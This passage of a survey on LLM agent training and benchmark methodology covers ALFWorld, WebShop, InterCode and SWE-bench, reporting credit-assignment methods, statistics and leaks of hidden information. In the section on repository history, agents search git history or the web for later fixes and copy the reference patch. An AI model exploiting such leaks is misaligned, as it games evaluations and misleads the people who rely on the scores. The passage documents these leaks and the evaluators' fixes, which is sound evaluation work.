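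The first row shows a bigger weakness. An agent that opens fifteen empty places has made real progress by ruling them out, because it must act on its history. But none of the three facts has changed, so it scores the same as an agent that stood still. Giving points for getting closer to the mug would not fix this, because it would reward lucky guesses about where the mug is. A progress score based on the world state is best suited to the part of the task after the search. Xiong and colleagues also considered feedback on subgoals often too sparse for training.

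### How each benchmark returns to an earlier state

ALFWorld's rules are deterministic, so a program can return to a state by reloading the game and entering the same commands. WebShop's search is deterministic too, so repeating the same searches and clicks leads back to the same page. The original WebShop software's random prices complicate this if the program has to restart the shop.

In InterCode's Bash tasks, a program can restore a state by rebuilding the container and rerunning the agent's commands. This requires a working reset, and the reset script did not always work before Westenfelder and colleagues fixed it. The SQL tasks are the easiest to restore, because only the agent's history needs restoring if its queries don't change the database. In the other benchmarks, a program has to restore both the state and the history.

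### Starting near the end

In a reverse curriculum, the agent first practises the last few steps of a task, then starts from earlier and earlier points. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) applies this to ALFWorld and WebShop. The method requires one successful reference trajectory for each training task. Training starts near the end of that trajectory, and whenever the agent's success rate from the current starting point reaches a threshold (60% in ALFWorld, 78% in WebShop), the starting point moves back three steps. Once the agent can solve most training tasks from the beginning, a second stage starts every attempt from the beginning and lets the agent explore away from the reference trajectories.

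The agent inherits the reference's history up to the starting point and chooses its own actions from there. Because it doesn't copy the reference, it avoids the problem of an informed teacher whose choices the student can't explain. In a heating task, early training covers only the microwave and the cabinet, because the history already shows where the mug was. The agent has to search for the mug only when the starting point moves back to before the mug was found.

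Each update also divides the credit between the opening and the rest of the attempt. From one starting point the agent makes eight openings, which are five actions long in the reverse stage. Openings with identical actions lead to the same endpoint. From each distinct endpoint $e$, the agent finishes the task twice, and the average result is the endpoint's value $\hat V(e)$. An opening gets credit for reaching a better endpoint than average, and a continuation gets credit for doing better than the other continuation from the same endpoint:

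$$A^{\text{open}}(e)=\hat V(e)-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{e'} m(e')\,\hat V(e'),\qquad A^{\text{cont}}(e,j)=R_{e,j}-R_{e,\text{other}},$$

where $m(e')$ is the number of openings that reached $e'$. In the following example, the weighted average value is $(4\times1+3\times0.5+1\times0)/8\approx0.69$.

| Endpoint | Openings that reach it | Results of the two continuations | Value | Credit for the opening | Credit for the continuations |
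|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the mug at the microwave | 4 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0, 0 |
| Holding the mug at the fridge | 3 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | −0.19 | 1, −1 |
| Still opening drawers | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0, 0 |

If an agent went to the fridge first and then recovered, GRPO would give the detour full positive credit. Here the detour gets negative credit and the recovery gets positive credit.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, this method reached 90.1% success on ALFWorld and 80.2% on WebShop, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter version, it reached 96.1% and 82.6%. On WebShop with the smaller model, the reverse curriculum alone reached 68.8%, adding the second stage raised this to 74.7%, and adding the divided credit raised it to 80.2%. About half the gain over GRPO therefore came from where training started, and less than a quarter from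 the divided credit. These shares are approximate because the GRPO figure comes from an earlier paper.

The agent needed the second stage because practice along the references had made it rigid. Late in the reverse stage on WebShop, all eight openings led to the same endpoint in 46% of groups, and groups averaged 2.21 distinct endpoints. After training switched to the agent's own routes, the average rose to 6.68.

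The method needs resets and a reference solution but does not read the world state. It can stall as GRPO does, because both kinds of credit are zero if every continuation fails. Starting near the goal makes this less likely. The ALFWorld scores are for seen rooms, and the reported spread comes from testing one trained model three times, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

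### Branching where the outcome is uncertain

*TSBPO* (Yu, Mu and Zhang, October 2026) has the training program choose restart points from the states that the agent has visited, whereas a reverse curriculum sets them in advance. In each ALFWorld update, the agent makes 90 full attempts across 15 tasks. The program then picks states from those attempts and runs 120 continuations from them. It saves a snapshot of the environment and the history at each state, and each continuation is limited to the steps that were left in the original attempt.

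Comparisons are useful only when outcomes differ, so the program looks for tasks and states likely to produce both successes and failures. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts include both is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

The chance that six attempts give mixed results is 97% when $p$ is 0.5 and 26% when $p$ is 0.05. When choosing single states, the program considers only those where every attempt so far has ended the same way, and estimates how likely a new attempt is to end differently. On WebShop, this method produced mixed results in 17 such states per update, compared with 8 for random branching. Yu and colleagues did not run the full test on the model trained with random branching, so the effect of this advantage on the success rate is unknown.

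The attempts form a tree, and each branch's credit is its average result minus the mean for all branches leaving the same state. A success earns 10 points. In the paper's example, five branches leave one state. One averages 4 points, because 40% of the attempts through it succeeded, and the other four average 0. The mean is 0.8, so the good branch gets 3.2 and the others get −0.8 each. This credit applies only to actions up to the next split, where a new comparison begins.

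Yu and colleagues add a second term from GiGPO, a 2025 algorithm that compares actions taken after the same observation in different attempts at the same task. Removing this term lowered WebShop success from 81.07% to 75.93%. The full method reached 97.79% in ALFWorld's seen rooms and 96.64% in unseen ones. Each version had only one training run. The model had first learned from successful games by the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol, and that step alone brought it to about 66% in seen rooms.

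Branching still mixes luck with skill. In 13% of the new ALFWorld continuations and 14% of the WebShop ones, the first action and the reply matched the original attempt, but the final result was different. The first action can't explain the difference in those cases, but it still gets part of the credit.

TSBPO needs resets but does not read the hidden state. The same branching could in principle run at test time as a tree search, in which the agent tries several routes and keeps the best. In WebShop, an agent can explore pages this way without special access, but it can't try out purchases. If it bought a product, read the reward and then rewound the shop, it would be using scoring data at test time, as the Choice oracle did.

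### Targets from random play

Every method so far depends on tasks that someone wrote. *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) makes training tasks from the environment alone. A program plays ALFWorld's training games by choosing random commands from the admissible-action list, for up to 500 steps a game. The researchers ran 5,120 episodes this way and collected observations such as "You heat the potato 1 using the microwave 1." They kept an observation only if replaying the same commands produced it three times in a row.

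Each of the 4,256 resulting tasks puts the agent at the start of the same game and asks it to get an observation with that exact text. The reward is 1 if any observation matches the target and 0 otherwise. Training uses GRPO and discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. In the potato example, the target names the potato and the appliance but not the potato's location, so the agent must find the potato and then carry out the right procedure.

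The method needs resets and the admissible-action list, which the game computes from the hidden state. It doesn't read the full list of facts, and its reward compares only text. A target can still contain information that a player would not normally start with. For example, one target lists everything in a closed fridge. Such information appears only in training tasks.

Lei and colleagues use this as a preparatory stage before ordinary reinforcement learning on ALFWorld's own tasks.

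| ALFWorld success rate, seen / unseen | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.7% / 31.3% | 74.3% / 76.1% |
| State2State only | 43.6% / 46.3% | 70.0% / 84.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 86.4% / 85.8% | 91.4% / 93.3% |
| State2State, then reinforcement learning | 90.7% / 93.3% | 97.1% / 97.8% |

By itself, the stage had mixed results. It lowered the larger model's score in seen rooms, and it lowered the smaller model's average from 23.6% to 21.0% on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. It was more useful as preparation for ordinary training. After it, the smaller model needed about 50 steps on ScienceWorld to reach a level that otherwise took about 150. The preparation took 80 steps, each of which could use several batches of attempts, so it saved little or no computation overall. The higher final scores are a stronger reason to use the method.

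Practice on random targets also seems to teach skills that carry over to other environments. Models prepared on random ScienceWorld targets and then trained on ALFWorld averaged 89.4%, compared with 86.9% for those prepared on ScienceWorld's own tasks and 86.1% for those with no preparation. Random exploration also produced better targets than exploration by a strong language model (55.5% against 52.6% on ScienceWorld). Lei and colleagues attribute this to the language model staying close to the kinds of tasks people write.

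Different states can produce the same observation, so a reward for matching an observation doesn't check whether the whole state matches. For example, an agent can heat the potato and leave every drawer in the house open, and the observation will still match. This is harmless for practising skills, but the reward can't check a goal that depends on several facts at once unless a single observation mentions them all.

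### Credit from the log alone

Some methods need neither hidden state nor resets, because they assign credit to actions using only the recorded text. The simplest relies on the reply "Nothing happens," which marks a failed action. Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025), in *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, on 42 expert demonstrations and then on its own successful games. When they gave zero credit to every action that received that reply, the success rate rose from 76% to 82% in seen rooms and from 68% to 76% in unseen ones. Deleting those actions from the record instead raised it only to 79% and 74%.

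They then made new training examples by inserting actions from a failed attempt into a successful attempt with the same goal, each followed by "Nothing happens." This raised the scores to 87% and 78%. Some of these replies are false, since an inserted action may have worked in the game it came from, but the inserted actions get no credit, so the model learns only to carry on after them. The method credits every command that works, useful or not, so opening and closing the same drawer ten times gets full credit.

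Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, ask the model itself which steps mattered. After a successful attempt, their method, HCAPO, puts the successful outcome into the prompt and measures how probable the model now finds each action that it took. Let $h_t$ be that score for the action at step $t$, $\bar h$ the average score over the attempt, and $T$ the number of steps. The credit is

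$$Q_t=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{h_t}{\bar h},\,0.8,\,1.2\right)\cdot 0.95^{\,T-t}\cdot R.$$

The method normalises this credit within the group and adds it to GRPO's signal. Because the model only rescores existing text, the extra step takes 8.3% of training time.

In theory, hindsight credit compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome. HCAPO instead compares the action's probability with those of the other actions in the same attempt, so it favours actions that are easy to predict. Tan and colleagues found that, as a result, the model in ALFWorld gave a high score to cleaning an object but sometimes a low one to the trip that made the cleaning possible. They corrected this by averaging each step's credit with the next step's. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 91.4% to 96.9% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 87.0%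 to 87.2%.

The model's judgement also has little influence on how much credit an action gets. The clipped ratio can make one action's credit at most 1.5 times another's, while the factor $0.95^{T-t}$ makes the last action of a 20-step attempt worth 2.7 times the first. That factor also gives an early action more credit in a short success than in a long one. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a preference for short attempts, which would fit the drop in average WebShop episodes from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. Tan and colleagues found that success rose steadily with the weight of the whole term, but that test can't separate the effect of the model's judgement from the effect of favouring short attempts. Fixing the ratio at 1 would separate them.

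All scores below are for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. GiGPO is a log-only method because it compares actions in attempts the agent has already made.

| Method | Needs beyond the final reward | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Nothing | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | Nothing | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| HCAPO | Nothing | 87.0% | 68.5% |
| Reverse curriculum of Du and colleagues | Resets and a successful reference for each training task | 90.1% | 80.2% |
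| TSBPO | Resets, after training on a stronger model's games | 97.8% | 81.1% |

HCAPO, which uses neither resets nor references, gained 14 points over GRPO on ALFWorld, compared with 17 for the reverse curriculum. On WebShop it gained only half as much as the reverse curriculum. These gaps do not isolate the value of resets, because both methods that use resets also had successful examples, and the test conditions differ. Xiong and colleagues' experiment is better controlled because IPR and ETO started from the same cloned model and demonstrations. In that experiment, the step values IPR obtained through resets added two to four points.

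## Hidden information that reaches the agent at test time

Researchers can train an agent with GiGPO using only the final reward, but at test time the released GiGPO agents read a list of admissible actions at every step. The game computes this list from its hidden state. In other test set-ups, the agent finds out when its answer is right, can retry a task it has failed, or can access the solution. An agent working in a real home or fixing a real bug would get little of this help.

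### The list of valid commands

Shridhar and colleagues stopped using action lists in 2020, after agents that relied on them overfitted and failed in the visual simulator. They concluded that the agents had not learned what objects are for or what must be true before a command works. Such a list is also hard to produce outside the text game, because a robot has no game engine to supply the valid commands. Someone would have to write the rules by hand, using a lot of household knowledge.

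Lists of valid commands are common again in work on language models. The ALFWorld prompts in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) and *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) both include the valid commands at every step. The baseline prompt in *Cortex* (2026) instead gives the available actions once, at the start. According to that prompt, the agent then receives only the latest observation.

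The list of available commands does not reveal what is inside a closed cabinet. "Take mug 1 from cabinet 4" appears only after the agent has opened the cabinet, when the observation mentions the mug too. But the list does give the agent the exact wording of commands, and it reduces how much the agent needs to know about household procedures. For example, an agent at the sink with a cloth in hand will find "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1" among its choices. The list also shows what the agent is carrying. The agent that picked up a hand towel and then repeatedly tried to take a cloth would have found no "take" command on its list.

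*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent acts better after learning to predict the environment's reply to a command. The researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B without rewarding any of them for completing tasks. One was rewarded for predicting the true reply, one for predicting a reply from a different situation, and one at random, by a simulated coin flip. They tested the same agents with and without the list. Without it, the prompt still described the format of a command.

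| Reward in training | One attempt, with list | One attempt, no list | Solved at least once in 64 attempts, with list | Solved at least once in 64 attempts, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.5% | 0.02% | 56.2% | 1.1% |
| For predicting the true reply | 37.3% | 9.0% | 83.9% | 52.9% |
| For predicting a mismatched reply | 34.6% | 14.5% | 83.2% | 70.8% |
| Random | 30.4% | 14.3% | 87.2% | 74.1% |

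Without the list, the untrained model succeeded in about one attempt in 5,000, and 98% of its steps executed no action. With the list, 63% still executed none. The list raised each trained version's single-attempt success rate by at least 16 points. It also changed their ranking, as the version trained on true replies came first of the three with the list and last without it. The differences between the trained versions are small enough that another training run might reorder some of them, but the effect of the list is much larger. Models stronger than this 2024 one presumably need the list less.

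Chen and Chen found that the list can replace the observations. Their search script only needs to determine whether the target object is at each place it visits. A version that took this fact from the list and ignored the observations also solved all 134 unseen games. When they added false "take" commands for the target at every place, the success rate of the version that used the list fell to 18.7%, while the version that used the observations still won every game.

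They ran similar tests on trained agents, which see the last two steps of the history, the current observation and the list.

| Agent, success rate in unseen rooms | Normal test | Observations emptied | False commands in the list | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.5% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 6.7% |
| GiGPO, 1.5 billion parameters | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% |
| GiGPO, 7 billion parameters | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% |

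The largest agent won 100 of the 134 games without reading any observations. It evidently uses both the observations and the commands, since it does fairly well with either one and badly with neither. Some of the losses may come from unfamiliarity, because the agents never saw blank observations or false commands in training. Chen and Chen suggest measuring this effect by training a control agent on altered games.

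An agent can also learn from the list that its last action failed. In another test, each valid command that handles an object had a 30% chance of doing nothing. The largest agent repeated the failed command in only 13 of 403 cases, so it mostly ignored the failure at first. It still won 87.3% of games, because it noticed the problem later, when the next command it wanted was not valid. This delay added an average of 7.4 steps.

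Chen and Chen also gave agents part of the world state by adding to the task the name of a place that holds the target. This hint raised the largest agent's success rate from 91.8% to 99.3%, eliminating ten of its eleven failures, so those ten were probably caused by searching. Before any training on ALFWorld, the same model rose from 18.7% to 36.6% with the hint. It still failed almost two thirds of games when it knew where to look, so its main weakness was something other than searching. When the hint was false, the trained agent went to the named place first in every game, and its success rate dropped to 64.9%.

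An agent can benefit from the list of valid commands without seeing it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes software that replaces an invalid command with a similarly worded one from the list. In one game, the agent asked to go to a garbage can when it was already there. That was not one of the 29 valid commands, so the software ran a different one. The log therefore contains a move that the model never chose, and the success rate partly measures the repair software.

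ALFWorld's visual version also leaks information, because it supplies a text description of the scene along with the image. *GTR* (2025), a method for training models that read images, removed the description so that the agent had to rely on the image. It still used the list of valid commands in training, subtracting a point for each invalid action.

Before each move, the program built by Yang, Tang and colleagues copied the running game once for every valid command, tried the command in the copy, and recorded the game's reply, the new list of valid commands and whether the game was won. This reveals what is on every open surface in the room from the starting position, without using a step. The contents of closed cabinets stay hidden until the agent stands in front of them, because opening one takes a second command. The researchers warn that the resulting scores are not comparable with those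 of agents without a simulator.

### Stopping when the reward reaches 1

In InterCode's "Try Again" mode, the agent sees the output of each command and its current reward, a number from 0 to 1. The prompt explains that a higher number means a closer answer. The episode also ends as soon as the reward reaches 1, so the agent cannot spoil a correct answer by continuing. Yang and colleagues designed the mode to find out how well models correct errors from feedback. In their other multi-turn modes, the agent doesn't see the reward and has to decide for itself when it has finished.

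| GPT-3.5, success rate | Bash | SQL | Sees the reward | Worked examples in the prompt | What ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | 34.5% | 10.5% | no | no | The first command |
| Try Again | 46.5% | 47.3% | yes | no | A reward of 1, or the turn limit |
| ReAct | 20.5% | 58.7% | no | yes | The agent, or the turn limit |
| Plan & Solve (writes a plan first) | 28.0% | 49.1% | no | yes | The agent |

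On Bash, Try Again beat ReAct by 26 points, but the reward signal can't explain the whole gap. ReAct scored 14 points below a single command, which had no reward signal either, so something about the ReAct set-up hurt the model, perhaps the format, the examples or the freedom to move past a correct answer. Plan & Solve, where the agent also decides when to stop, did worse than a single command too. Try Again's 12-point gain over a single command had to come from the combination of up to nine more turns, the output of earlier commands and the reward signal.

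The comparison goes the other way on SQL, where ReAct won by 11 points without the signal. In one of its worked examples, the first query fails because the model guessed a table name, and the model then lists the tables and looks up the columns. An agent that copies those two steps finds the names it lacks. Only 7% of ReAct's SQL commands failed to run, compared with 46% under Try Again. When Yang and colleagues put a description of the tables in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 67.9% with a single query and 72.8% with Try Again, so the signal and the extra turns together added only about five points once the model knew the column names.

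Their results also show how much a grader helps in choosing between answers. On Bash, ReAct solved 41 of the 200 tasks and Plan & Solve solved 56, but they had only 21 in common. Running both methods and using a grader to keep whichever answer was right would score 38%, ten percentage points above Plan & Solve alone, without either method getting better at writing commands.

A fair test of the signal would run the Try Again prompt twice, once as it is and once without the reward, with the agent submitting its own answer. The InterCode paper doesn't include this test. Until someone runs it, Try Again scores should be compared only with each other.

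### Second attempts and matched examples

Reflexion, a method that Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets an agent retry a task it has failed. After each failure, the agent writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again.

The agent has to learn that it failed, and the amount of hidden information this requires varies by benchmark. An ALFWorld agent can tell by itself, because the game reports a win. A WebShop agent learns that it bought the wrong product only from the reward function, so its next attempt starts with some of the scoring data.

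In ALFWorld, the larger advantage comes from replaying the same game, with every object back in its original place. Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in any of twenty closed places, and the agent has 30 commands. Checking a place takes two commands, so the agent can check fifteen places and finds the mug 75% of the time. If it fails and writes down which fifteen were empty, it needs at most ten commands to find the mug on the second attempt. It now finds the mug every time by the second attempt, but it has not become better at searching, and its chance of finding the mug on the first attempt at a new game would still be 75%.

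More attempts raise the score even if the agent learns nothing from them, as the last two columns of Che and colleagues' table show. The untrained model with the list solved 11.5% of games in a single attempt and 56.2% at least once in 64. If every game had been equally hard for it, 64 attempts would have solved almost all of them:

$$1-(1-0.115)^{64}\approx 0.9996.$$

The actual figure is much lower because the model's successes were concentrated in some games, and it never solved others. A method that learns from failure should therefore be compared with plain repetition on the same games, with the same number of attempts.

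Worked examples can also supply help that a real task would not. *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (2024) includes in its ALFWorld prompt one complete game of the same task type as the test game. An agent that has to heat a mug has just read how another object was found, heated in the microwave and taken to its destination. The example gives the fixed sequence of steps for the task type, though not the mug's location. Chen and Chen's script needed only that sequence and a search order to win.

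This is mild help, because software can usually identify the task type from the goal sentence, which ALFWorld builds from a few templates. But someone must have sorted the tasks into six types beforehand, and the method needs a solved example of each. The method also has the model propose several actions at each step and picks one by a vote or a score. This step uses only the model's own output, so it needs no hidden information.

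### Later fixes in a repository's history

A code-repair task starts from a project as it stood before the fix. If the project uses git, the agent's copy can also contain later commits (recorded changes), including the reference patch. An agent that searches the commit history can then find the fix and copy it, which a programmer could not do with a new bug.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found this problem in SWE-bench-Multilingual, a version of the benchmark with projects in several programming languages. The code that built the test environments removed later commits from Python projects. For projects in other languages, it only removed the link to the online repository, so the full commit history stayed on the agent's disk. Task descriptions sometimes mention the number of the pull request that contains the fix, and an agent could search the history for that number.

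The researchers then removed the later commits and ran eight models on the 300 multilingual tasks again. No model scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points (24 tasks), Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0 (6 tasks). Each figure comes from a single run, so a two-point drop could be chance.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found the same fault in the public SWE-Bench Pro environments. Correcting it lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.5% to 50.6%, and other models lost less. They also compared 66 published scores with results from their own runs, which used the same agent software for every model. Five published scores were above the range those runs supported, four of them on SWE-Bench Pro. Access to later fixes could explain this, but so could differences in agent software.

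These drops are in the single digits, so most of the successes did not depend on the leak. But the leak distorts comparisons between models because it gives the most help to those that search the commit history. Two models a few points apart could swap ranks once the later commits are removed.

Evaluators have closed the leak in several ways. *Claw-SWE-Bench* deletes only the commits made after the task's starting point. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) replaces the whole Git history with a single commit. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) keeps the history but forbids agents to read it. Where the agent software can't block `git log` and `git show`, the two main commands for reading the history, the evaluators search the transcript afterwards and count any successful run that used either one as a failure.

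The rule is easy to apply, but it fails agents that read the commit history for harmless reasons, and git has other commands that can display an old change. Deleting the history is more reliable, but deleting all of it also removes information that a programmer would have. In the vulnerability study, one agent's task mentioned that the bug was a regression, meaning that something that used to work had broken. The agent searched the history for the original fix, found it with one query, and copied it almost line for line. The study counts this as a leak, but a maintainer would do much the same. If the earlier fix predates the bug, only a benchmark that keeps the older commits can test whether an agent knows to look there.

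Even if the record has been cleaned, an agent that can go online can find the fix in the project's current code, which is public. The vulnerability study found that agents also reached fixes by web search, and it warns that blocking only the record or only the web is not enough. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* therefore also bars agents from fetching web pages. Some issue reports link to screenshots or discussions that explain the bug, and agents can't open them under this rule.

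## What a result on these benchmarks shows about a training method

A benchmark can test a training method only if its software supplies the signal that the method learns from. DAgger needs an expert that can label any situation the student reaches, and ALFWorld can provide one. WebShop has a graded reward and a search engine, which suits methods that learn from partial success or learn to write queries. InterCode returns real output and error messages, which an agent can use to correct its mistakes.

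| Method family | ALFWorld | WebShop | InterCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels from an informed teacher | Good fit: the teacher can label any state, and object placements follow habits a student can learn | Possible: the scoring data identify the target, but the student can't know its name | Poor fit in Bash, where the reference command assumes untouched files; better in SQL |
| Reinforcement learning from the final reward | Pass or fail | Graded, but the grading favours buying early | Graded, but Bash gives up to 0.72 for doing nothing useful |
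| Restarts and branching | Exact, by replaying commands | Exact if prices are fixed | Rebuild the container in Bash; almost free in SQL |
| Learning to look for information | Searching closed places | Writing queries and comparing products | Listing tables and columns |
| Self-correction | Weak fit: every failed command gets the same reply | Weak fit: a wrong purchase ends the episode | Good fit |

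For WebShop, *SERO* (2026) builds a scripted teacher from the target product's identifier and required options. The script tries a prepared query, then the product's full name, then the first eight words of that name. Once it reaches the product, it selects the options and buys. To copy the second query, a student would have to guess the name of a product it had never seen.

Researchers often don't use WebShop's graded reward. Yu and colleagues gave 10 points for a perfect purchase and none for anything else, so their WebShop result, like an ALFWorld result, is evidence about learning from pass-or-fail outcomes.

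ALFWorld's six task types also favour methods that pool experience across tasks. *BLPO* (2026) compares an action such as picking up the target with other kinds of action at the same stage of other tasks, using rules the researchers wrote for each environment. When they limited the comparisons to attempts at the same task, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate in unseen rooms fell from 91.5% to 82.0%. Tasks that share fewer steps would offer fewer comparisons, and every new environment would need new rules.

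### Differences of one or two games

LEAP's students solved 91.0% of the unseen ALFWorld games after one round and 91.8% after three, which is 122 and 123 games out of 134. If the 134 games are a sample of the tasks that could arise in new rooms, the 95% interval around the first score extends about five points each way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.91\times 0.09}{134}}\approx 0.048.$$

The difference between the two rounds is therefore meaningless, but the first round's gain of 34 games over the cloned student is far too large to be explained by luck in which games were chosen.

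Two agents can be compared more precisely when they play the same games, because only the games that one wins and the other loses help show which is better. McNemar's test counts those games. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), two versions of an ALFWorld agent scored 65.7% and 64.2%. Three games favoured the first version and one favoured the second, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.617), so the researchers called it a tie. If two agents are equally good, each such game is equally likely to favour either one. The chance that five out of five favour the same agent is 6%, and for six out of six it is 3%. On 134 games, a lead of fewer than six games, or 4.5 points, therefore can't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

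InterCode scores are even less precise. On Bash, LEAP's larger student scored 71.8% and GPT-4o scored 71.3%. The test used only two of the four sets that make up InterCode's 200 Bash tasks, so the half-point gap is less than one task. The two sets appear to hold 87 tasks, since 71.3% is 62 out of 87, which would make the 95% confidence interval about 9.5 points each way. The student's 71.8% does not match a whole number of wins out of 87, so it may be an average over several runs.

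Repeating the same tasks narrows the confidence interval less than the number of attempts suggests. Yu and colleagues made six attempts at each of WebShop's 500 test requests and succeeded in 81.07% of the 3,000 episodes. Treating the episodes as independent would give a margin of error of 1.4 points. But attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so Yu and colleagues resampled whole requests instead and got an interval of 78.0% to 84.1%.

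Testing on more tasks helps more than making more attempts at each task. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), which tests written instructions for agents, set aside 2,133 of ALFWorld's 3,553 training games as a test set. With the instructions, the agent won 603 games it lost without them, and lost 93 it won without them. The gain was 23.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.2 to 28.3. Testing on training games suits methods that change only an agent's instructions, but it would be misleading for a model that had already trained on those games.

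These intervals leave out the variation between training runs, which can be larger. *BLPO* reports 68.7% in unseen rooms for RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to GRPO, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points over three training runs. A paper with a single run could easily have reported 58% or 79% for the same method. The standard deviation for GRPO was only 2.5 points, so a researcher can't know in advance how many runs are enough.

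### Different tests under the same name

Choudhury and Sodhi measured GPT-4o at 65.7% in ALFWorld's unseen rooms and at a task score of 58.4 on WebShop. *BLPO* lists GPT-4o at 46.0% and 31.8. The prompts, worked examples and model versions may all differ. The 27-point gap on WebShop is larger than many of the gains that papers attribute to training.

Baselines copied from other papers cause a similar problem. Du and colleagues list GiGPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 86.7% in seen rooms, the figure from its original paper. *BLPO* lists it at 90.2%, a figure from a later paper. In *Role-Agent*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size to predict the results of its own actions, and it reached 90.9%. That is 4.2 points above the first baseline and 0.7 above the second, which is one game out of 140.

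The test games also vary. *ACCORD* (2026) uses an "unseen split" of 109 games instead of 134, and *ReSkill* (2026) pools the seen and unseen games into one overall score. *AGENTGYM* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 ALFWorld tasks, and *Harness-R1* (2026) uses 500. The two standard test sets hold only 274 games in total, so the *Harness-R1* test must include training games or repeats. *ReSkill* also reports training on about 3,800 games, but ALFWorld has only 3,553 training games, or 3,827 games including both test sets. The figure may loosely describe the whole benchmark, but if it is accurate, the agent trained on nearly all the test games.

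Step limits matter most in long searches. If there are twenty closed places to check, LEAP's limit of 30 steps allows an agent to check only fifteen, while the more common limit of 50 allows it to check them all. Counting several attempts also raises scores. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports one agent at 65.7% on a single attempt and 84.3% within five, and prints the two figures side by side so they are not confused. *Harness-R1* labels the one method that gets a second attempt.

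Finally, researchers choose which version of the trained model to test. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses whichever of the last three saved versions has the highest validation success. If the three are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of two points, picking the highest and reporting its score on those same games raises the result by about 1.7 points on average.

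The variants in the table below appear in papers from 2024 to 2026. *EVOKE* (2026), a method for drawing out what a model already knows about the world, is one of the clearest about its choices.

| Choice | Variants |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld step limit | 30 (Choudhury and Sodhi); 50 (Yu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, *EVOKE*) |
| ALFWorld test games | 140 seen and 134 unseen, reported separately (*EVOKE*, Yu and colleagues) or pooled (*ReSkill*); 109 (*ACCORD*); 200 (Xi and colleagues); 500 (*Harness-R1*); 2,133 from the training pool (*HarnessMinusMinus*) |
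| WebShop step limit | 15 (Yu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues) |
| WebShop test requests | 200 (Xi and colleagues); 500 (Yu and colleagues, *Harness-R1*) |
| WebShop catalogue | 1,000 products (Yu and colleagues); 1.18 million (Wang and colleagues) |
| Admissible-action list | At every step (*EVOKE*); once, at the start (the baseline in *Cortex*) |
| Training runs | One (Yu and colleagues); three (*BLPO*) |

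The action list is now common in WebShop as well. The prompt in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) instructs the agent to choose exactly one action from the list.

### Scores in late 2026

Success rates on ALFWorld are already close to the maximum. The table gives the strongest recent results, with a search script and the human experts of 2022 for comparison.

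| | Model size | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on random targets, then reinforcement learning (Lei and colleagues, August 2026) | 8 billion | 97.1% | 97.8% | |
| TSBPO (Yu and colleagues, October 2026) | 1.5 billion | 97.8% | 96.6% | 81.1% |
| *BLPO* (November 2026) | 7 billion | 97.1% | 93.0% | 79.4% |
| Reverse curriculum (Du and colleagues, November 2026) | 7 billion | 96.1% | | 82.6% |
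| Search script of Chen and Chen | No model | 98.6% | 100% | |
| Human experts (2022) | | | | 59.6% |

An agent that scores 97.8% fails three of the 134 unseen games. Even with a perfect score, a new method could beat it by only three games, fewer than the six needed for a clear result.

The script is a reason for caution in interpreting the last few points of a score, and automatic optimisation can produce something very similar. In *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), a program called Meta-Harness rewrote the software around a small language model to raise its ALFWorld score. The result was a fixed controller with a table of likely places for 47 kinds of object and rules for recognising the task sentences. It never called the language model, so its success rate measures only the controller.

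ALFWorld can still separate agents under harder conditions. When Chen and Chen ran their script with 30% of object-handling commands silently failing, its success in unseen rooms fell from 100% to 33.6%. Adding a rule to repeat any such command that gets the reply "Nothing happens." brought it back to 100%. The standard games never require this check. Learning speed is another useful measure. Halfway through training, the smaller *BLPO* agent solved 80.7% of games, while an agent trained with HGPO, an earlier method, solved 65.0%, a much wider gap than at the end.

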